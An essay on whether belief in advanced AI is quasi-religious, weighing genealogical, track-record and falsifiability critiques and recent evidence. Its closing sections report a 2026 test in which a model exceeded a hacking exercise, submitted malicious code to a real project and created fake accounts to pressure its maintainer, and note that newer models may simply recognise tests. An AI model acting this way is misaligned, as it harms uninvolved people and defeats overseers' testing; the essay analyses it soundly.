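Eliezer Yudkowsky's early writing is as explicit as Goertzel's. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, written when he was about twenty, he named one principle "Apotheosis", the Greek word for becoming a god, and promised endless life and growth to every human being. He later told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. The essay is therefore good evidence of where his thinking started, but his current beliefs have to be judged from later statements. One of these, a remark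 about one day reaching the stars, suggests that some of the old hope survives.

### Demons and godlike machines

Musk's best-known remark on the subject is "we are summoning the demon", from a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014. He had just called AI probably the biggest threat to humanity's existence and suggested that governments should oversee it. He compared its developers to the man in the story who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. Musk later founded an AI company himself, which makes the remark embarrassing, but the metaphor is about overconfidence and doesn't imply a belief in demons.

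Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, made this comparison before Musk did. In his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.*, he warned against using "the magic of modern automatization" for private profit or nuclear war. He was invoking the sin of sorcery to tell engineers to be careful, though Labowe-Stoll, in *The Deep Spiritual History of AI*, treats the warning as a sign of the field's religious inheritance.

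The investor Ian Hogarth popularised the term "God-like AI" in an April 2023 Financial Times essay that called for the AI race to slow down. He thought the initials AGI failed to convey how much was at stake. He defined God-like AI as a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself and can transform the world around it. "God-like" therefore described the computer's power, and Hogarth used the word to argue against building one in a hurry. If he was right about the companies, the phrase supports the claim that some of them are trying to build something with the powers of a god, but it does not show that he revered it.

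Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the AP that "it really is godlike". The story doesn't include the question he was answering or make clear what "it" referred to. Hinton also wants the public to press politicians to act on the risks, and he thinks that religion "will be in trouble" if people create other thinking beings, because they may stop believing that God made humans in his image. The reporter, not Hinton, opens the story by comparing him to a modern-day prophet and writes that some chief executives have not been "converted".

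### Remarks about other people

The AP also published a list of eight quotations to show how the industry talks, which appears in The Independent's *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI*. Three come from people criticising others: Mark Zuckerberg, the physicist Max Tegmark and Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute. Three more, from Kurzweil, Altman and Dario Amodei, contain no religious words. Hinton's is the one about religion being in trouble. Only the investor Peter Thiel approvingly connects AI with a religious tradition, saying that it may be strange not to relate technology to the Bible. Thiel is a Christian, so he is applying an existing religion rather than a new one.

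In June 2024, Mark Zuckerberg told the YouTuber Kane Sutter that he finds it "a pretty big turnoff" when people in the industry talk about building "this one true AI", almost as if they think they are creating God. He added that "that's just not what we're doing". Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg doesn't want to hear your talk about an AI 'God'* (2024) covers the conversation, and Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Sounds Off on Developing AI* quotes him more fully.

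Zuckerberg did not name anyone, and he had a commercial reason for the contrast. Meta was giving its Llama models away, and he said that this did not hurt its revenue, though it would hurt companies that sell access to their models, according to Fortune (2025). He seems to have objected to "one" more than to "God". In an August 2026 manifesto, he still said the main danger was a single entity with too much control, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

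Labowe-Stoll's essay reports Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, as stating that AI is "about creating God", and lists him among people who supposedly see their work that way. Mensch had told the New York Times in April 2024 that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God", that he was a strong atheist, and "so I don't believe in AGI" (quoted more fully in Hogg (2024), *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger*). He was making the critics' own accusation against his rivals. His inference is poor, because the non-existence of God has no bearing on what a computer will be able to do. Hogg also points out that Mensch wanted light regulation in Europe, which gave him a reason to play down the more alarming forecasts.

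In the same essay, Labowe-Stoll also wrongly says that Alan Turing did not reject the "theological objection" to thinking machines. In his 1950 paper, Turing stated the objection and then wrote, "I am unable to accept any part of this". He answered it in theological terms for the sake of argument, and Labowe-Stoll quotes that answer as though it were Turing's own view.

Accounts of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, are better sourced, though most of the sources are anonymous. The Atlantic spoke to ten current and former employees in 2023, and three who had worked with him said he had begun to behave "like a spiritual leader" (quoted by Gravestein). He often repeated the phrase "feel the AGI" and led staff in chanting it at the company's 2022 holiday party. The magazine also reported that at a gathering of company leaders he burned a wooden effigy representing an AI with the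 wrong aims. Employees turned the chant into an emoji for their office chat, so at least some found it funny.

The journalist Karen Hao later interviewed about 90 current and former employees for a book. Fortune (2025) relays her account of a 2023 meeting at which Sutskever said that "we're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI". One researcher told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who expected AGI to bring about a literal rapture, though "rapture" was the researcher's word. Sutskever's own reason for the bunker was that governments would want the technology badly enough to put its makers in danger, and he told colleagues that going inside would be optional. The chant and the effigy are the best evidence of ritual inside a leading AI company.

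### Insiders who object to the religious manner

In March 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on Twitter that he sometimes thought much of the "breathless enthusiasm" for AGI was "misplaced religious impulses from people brought up in a secular culture". Samuel quoted this in her article, and Preaching Today repeats it. Clark was explaining the enthusiasm, but he did not say that the enthusiasts were wrong about the technology. Two years later he told Politico that he expected powerful AI systems by late 2026 or early 2027. Willison (2025) discusses that interview in *Politico*.

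His colleague Balwit doubts that AI researchers are filling a gap left by lost faith. She says the work itself pushed her towards questions about what people are and what comes after them. She now attends churches and synagogues and prays, though she is agnostic and has so far heard no clear answer. If her experience is common, religious talk in AI labs may result from working on AI and tell us little about why people took up the work.

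Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns against "doomerism" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026. He defines the term to include any "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. He complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. In a footnote, he applies the same standard to optimists and recalls that his earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, began by rejecting "a prophecy of salvation". His entry in the AP's list of religious language comes from that earlier essay.

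The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, replied that Amodei's term "quasi-religious" was an ad hominem attack that lowered the status of people more worried than Amodei and helped Amodei escape the same label. He thought it was a mistake to treat plain arguments about physical consequences as religious. As an example of real religious language, he cited Marc Andreessen, who had called AI the "Philosopher's Stone". He also teased Amodei for running a company named Anthropic and for opening his essay with a scene from the film *Contact*. This teasing somewhat resembles the pattern matching that Mowshowitz objected to.

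Mowshowitz is right about the label. Amodei did not name the people he meant, so readers cannot check whether they lacked evidence, which would be the serious fault. But Amodei also argues elsewhere in the essay that predictions of inevitable doom mistake a loose theory of incentives for a proof, and the strength of that argument does not depend on whether the people he had in mind used religious language. He uses religious words himself, calling the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage" that will test humanity's "spirit" and "soul".

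### From words to beliefs

A remark is weaker evidence of belief when the speaker had other reasons to make it. Altman had reason to impress investors and Hogarth to alarm readers, so either might have chosen the same words without any religious feeling. A software designer in Sunnyvale had less to gain when he spoke to a scholar of religion about twenty-five years ago. The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past* (2026) records his prediction that artificial intelligences "will be our spirits", too complex to understand, and that people will have to bargain with them. He was probably sincere, but he was describing something closer to animism than to the Christian story that critics usually find in such remarks, and he expected to bargain with these spirits, which is different from worshipping them.

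Selective quotation can also mislead. Altman has given hundreds of interviews, and quoting only his sentences about magic and angels will make him sound like a preacher. The same method would make football managers sound religious too. A fairer study would count the religious phrases in everything a group of AI executives said in a year and compare the total with that for executives in another fast-growing industry. A high count would still not show whether the speakers meant what they said, so conduct such as Levandowski's tax filings or Sutskever's effigy is more informative than word choice.

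Samuel holds that most technologists don't recognise the religious ideas they are recycling, so she would expect them to sound secular, as they usually do. Her theory can explain both executives who talk about God and those who never mention him, so their vocabulary isn't much of a test of it. The phrase "magic intelligence in the sky" therefore added less to her case than its fame suggests.

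## Whether the resemblance counts against the belief

Machines might still come to outthink people even if every executive who talks about gods meant it literally. A critic needs a further argument to get from "this resembles a religion" to "this is probably wrong". The main ones are that the belief has a suspect origin, that similar prophecies have always failed, and that its defenders would accept nothing as evidence against it.

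### Where the belief came from

A genealogical argument tries to discredit a belief by showing where it came from. The usual reply is that this commits the genetic fallacy of treating a belief's origin as though it settled whether the belief is true. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring shape of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because it explains how benzene behaves, regardless of how Kekulé thought of it.

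The origin of a belief matters more when no other evidence supports it. If Kekulé had offered only the daydream, his colleagues would have had no reason to believe him, since he might have dreamed of a snake whatever the shape of benzene. A good genealogical argument therefore has to show that people would have held the belief whether or not it was true, and that they have no independent evidence for it. A critic who traces the idea of superintelligence back to the Book of Revelation has shown at most the first of these. Even an argument that showed both would establish only that people's confidence in the belief is unjustified.

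Thomas Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, accepts much of the critics' history, though he is a visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. He notes that late medieval theologians were frightened by the idea of a God of unlimited power, and distinguished what God could do from what God actually does. He likens this to the distinction between unaligned and aligned superintelligence. He also describes the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval radicals who threw off moral restraint in order to become divine, as "the spiritual accelerationists of their day". He claims that monotheism shaped European thought so thoroughly that secular people inherit its habits without reading any theology, but he does not show that anyone at an AI company has read about the Brethren.

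In 1949, the German philosopher Karl Löwith made an argument of this kind against the modern age as a whole. He held that the idea of progress was a secular form of Christian eschatology, in which people still expected history to move toward a goal but no longer believed that God was directing it. If Löwith was right, this would seriously undermine modern people's claim to rely on their own reasons and to have broken with dogma.

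Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that the idea of progress had grown out of the failure of Christian prophecy. As the predicted end of the world failed to come, people gradually came to see history as something they made themselves through discoveries and inventions. But Christianity had also taught them to ask what history was for, and they kept asking after the Christian answer no longer convinced them. They then stretched the modest idea that knowledge accumulates into a theory of history's purpose. Blumenberg thought the modest idea was sound, and blamed the stretching on Christianity for having led people to expect an answer.

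Blumenberg's account fits AI better than Löwith's does. Some claims about AI are alarming but modest in Blumenberg's sense, such as that computers may soon do most intellectual work and that nobody can yet guarantee how very capable ones will behave. The claim that a machine will answer every question and bring history to a happy end is a stretched one. The same person can make both kinds of claim in one essay, but evidence for one kind is not evidence for the other.

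Moynihan adds a distinction from his 2020 book on the history of human extinction. An apocalypse fulfils a moral order, because the just receive their reward and history turns out to have had a meaning. After extinction, nobody is left to judge or be saved, so the moral order ends while the universe continues. This difference in doctrine means that Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecast that everyone will die does not closely match prophecies of the end.

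However, the distinction is a better defense of the fear of AI than of the hope. Many people who expect extinction from a misaligned superintelligence also expect abundance, and perhaps endless life, from an aligned one. Together, these expectations look much more like the salvation and doom in Sigal Samuel's comparison.

Moynihan concedes that inherited expectations may still distort thinking about AI, and suspects that he overstretched his own ideas at the end of his book. He worries most about the hope that aligned AGI will bring history to a final, perfect state, which people must then quickly lock in and spread across the universe. He would rather aim for a world that is "survivable rather than solved". He also insists that none of this rules out a risk of extinction from AI. His concession gives readers a reason to be suspicious when someone promises finality or says there is no time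 for debate, but no reason to doubt a report that a model has written malicious code.

### The record of failed prophecies

A critic can argue from the track record of similar claims without considering the belief's origins. In *The AI messiah*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ryan Briggs (2022) imagines a man who announces that God is coming, perhaps in 200 years but perhaps in 20. The man says that people will have heaven on earth if they prepare and will all die if they don't. Briggs thinks most arguments for investing heavily in alignment research have this form. Humanity has heard many such claims and all of them have been wrong so far, so he gives them almost no weight. A survey of experts inside the movement would not change his mind, since deferring to insiders would have misled people about earlier prophecies too.

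This is a better argument than Maciej Cegłowski's remark about people in robes, because it depends on a track record and not on how believers look. The difficulty is choosing the reference class, the group of past cases used to judge how likely a new claim is. A commenter on the post listed other claims that would have sounded wild: a physicist warning of atomic weapons in 1942, a doctor calling for a lockdown in January 2020, and a scout telling the Aztec court in 1519 about strangers in giant boats. The Aztec empire fell even though its priests had a terrible record of predicting disaster.

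Briggs answered that he meant a narrower class, in which a god-like creature is coming and will bring either paradise or ruin. But the base rate depends on whether AI is classed with gods, where it is close to zero, or with guns and steam engines, where it is much higher. Counting past cases cannot settle which description is right. Another reader asked what a sensible person should think if prayers to the approaching god already worked and companies were making billions from them. Briggs later wrote that he was as sceptical as ever of messianic claims about AI, but that this was no reason for complacency.

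*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a longer essay by an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies, compares AI researchers with climate scientists. All 17 climate models in one assessment, published between 1970 and 2000, correctly projected warming, and ten got the amount about right. By contrast, AI researchers had mostly produced disappointments. A 1973 British report found that workers in the field felt let down by 25 years of results, and a Japanese project begun in 1981 spent $850 million before it fizzled out in 1992.

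The essay also notes that nobody can ever look back on human extinction. It treats this as a problem for people who forecast extinction, but it is also a problem for the critics' count of failed predictions. Every past prediction that humanity would die out must have failed, or nobody would be here to count. Failed predictions of the Second Coming are different because that event would have left witnesses.

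It is fair to judge a field by its own predictions, and by that standard this one does better now than when the essay appeared. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He had expected AI to reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, a more bullish forecast than most. It reached 94 per cent by September. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short record, however, and it covers forecasts of what AI can do. Forecasts that AI will kill everyone have no comparable record of success.

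### When evidence outweighs a bad record

Bayes' rule shows how strong the specific evidence has to be. In its simplest form it uses odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that of every 1,000 claims that some new power will soon escape human control, one comes true. The odds that any one of these claims is true are then 1 to 999. If someone finds evidence that is 50 times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false, the odds rise to 50 to 999, a probability of about 5 per cent. A second, independent piece of evidence that is 40 times likelier if the claim is true would raise the odds to 2,000 to 999, or about 67 per cent. With this base rate, the claim becomes more likely than not once these ratios, multiplied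 together, exceed 999.

The result depends heavily on the reference class. If the right base rate is one in 50, the first piece of evidence alone brings the claim to roughly even odds. The result also depends on whether the evidence is independent. If the second piece comes from the same people and they would probably have produced it anyway, its ratio might be 2, and the claim would reach only about 9 per cent.

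A cult's irrefutable-sounding proof has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because cults have such proofs whether or not their claims are true. So Briggs is right to ignore eloquence and conviction, but he can't ignore observations that would be surprising if the claim were false. The claim can also matter without being probable, since few people would board an aeroplane with a 5 per cent chance of crashing.

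### Whether anything could prove it wrong

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered the religious comparison in *Reform AI Alignment* in November 2022, during a year at OpenAI. He granted that there was some truth in it, but wrote that "technological progress actually happens regardless of whether you believe in it." For example, aeroplanes exist even though they are a bit like the dream of Icarus.

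This reply works against the claim that a religious-sounding hope must be false, but it cannot show which fantasies will come true. The alchemists were right about gold, but they also hoped for an elixir of life, which nobody has made. Aaronson himself thought it already certain that AI would transform civilisation, and added that this did not mean it would turn the earth into paperclips or give people eternal life in a simulation.

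Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a charge that this reply does not answer. They founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they are also defending themselves. They call the method of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, "more theology than science". They object to how the book reasons as well as to its conclusions. A flat-earther is also wrong, but starts from observations. Yudkowsky and Soares, they argue, build long chains of abstract reasoning about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist, explain them through parables, and then treat whatever happens as compatible with the theory.

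Barnett and colleagues' best example is the friendliness of today's chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares say this friendliness is weak evidence about an AI's motives, because developers trained the AI to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could explain away anybody's kindness this way. They argue that a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but that the idea is absurd without specific evidence.

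The biscuits are a poor comparison, because people know from long experience that very few colleagues are poisoners, whereas nobody has experience of machines more capable than people. Yudkowsky and Soares are making a point about likelihood ratios. If training would produce friendly talk whatever a machine's motives, hearing it should barely change anyone's mind about those motives. This is a respectable argument, but someone who discounts good behaviour because of training has to say which behaviour would be reassuring.

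Two parts of the charge are also in tension. Barnett and colleagues say that the theory makes no clear predictions, but also that it would most naturally predict AIs caught plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely if ever see. If it does predict that, it is testable and has done badly so far. Their complaint would then be that its defenders dodge the result, which is a fault in the defenders. Commenters on the essay added that some dangers may not appear until systems are very capable, and that reasoning about a future machine can be sound before there is one to test. One thought the argument about "alien" motives was a red herring, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous.

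Evidence could help settle the underlying disagreement. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers get only one try, because safety methods developed on weak systems must work the first time on a system strong enough to defeat humanity. Barnett and his fellow Mechanize founders expect a long middle period in which AI systems resemble Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. They think engineers will notice and correct problems during that period, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. If fixes made on weaker models kept working on much stronger ones, that would count against Yudkowsky and Soares, while repeated failures would count against Barnett and his cofounders.

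Some people in AI safety already accept this kind of test. Aaronson divided the field into an "Orthodox" branch around Yudkowsky and a "Reform" branch, to which he belonged. He wrote that Reform members study existing systems because little else can tell them whether their ideas work. Daniel Kokotajlo, now a well-known AI forecaster, commented below the post that the Orthodox also know such feedback is hard to get, and that this is why they are so pessimistic.

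### Testing the parts separately

"Belief in AGI" covers at least three beliefs, and different things would count against each:

- **General AI will arrive soon.** Years of stalled progress despite more computing power would count against this, as would systems that excel at a few subjects and stay poor at the rest.
- **People may lose control of it.** It would count against this if more capable models became steadily better at respecting limits, including when they had something to gain and thought nobody was checking.
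- **It will bring utopia and immortality.** Failure to slow ageing even with very capable AI would count against immortality. Great wealth that left most people no better off would count against utopia.

The events of 2026 matter most for the belief that general AI is coming soon. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers and found the steps valid. In September, OpenAI had published a solution to another famous problem,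 on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

Experts had not expected this so early. Both problems are among the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance of AI solving one of these problems, or substantially helping to, by 2040. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median date for a result of this kind was about 2054.

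A machine that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis is plainly not a product of religious imagination. But mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answer, and most work can't be checked that way. It is also unclear how much credit the machine deserves. The headline of Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits AI, while Williams's headline credits the mathematician. Todd observes that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or economic output, as most forecasters expected.

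The best evidence against "soon" is a survey from June, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events, said 2047.

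These dates are hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone who studies AI holds millenarian beliefs. But they are less reassuring than they look, because the panel answered in April and May, before either proof, and a single occupation that is hard to automate would be enough to delay the milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who already expected faster progress, wrote in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become slightly shorter. They forecast when an AI will be so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. Prophets also revise their dates, but these forecasters explain their model and predict an event that outsiders could recognise.

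The most informative case on loss of control began in July 2026 as a hacking exercise. The UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the usual safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

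Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

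This supports one of Yudkowsky and Soares's points, that a model's agreeable answers are a poor guide to what it will do. It also undercuts the suggestion that worries about control rest only on parables. But Mythos 5 was pursuing a task that people had given it, and nothing suggests that it wanted power or meant to harm humanity. Barnett and colleagues would point out that cheating to finish a job is a very human failing, and they expect future risks to resemble faults that existing systems already have.

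Their faith in gradual correction also has some support, since newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved or better at recognizing tests, and the replays can't fully separate the two explanations.

None of this evidence shows that a superintelligence would kill everyone. The incident shows that a model can ignore limits, and the proofs show that AI can outdo experts in a demanding field, but people can still only argue about whether a far more capable system would turn on humanity and whether it would succeed. The hopes are even further from being tested. A proof about prime numbers has no bearing on whether doctors can stop ageing or on who would share in the wealth that AI produced. No experiment could settle whether an uploaded copy is the same person, because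 a perfect copy would sincerely report having survived either way.
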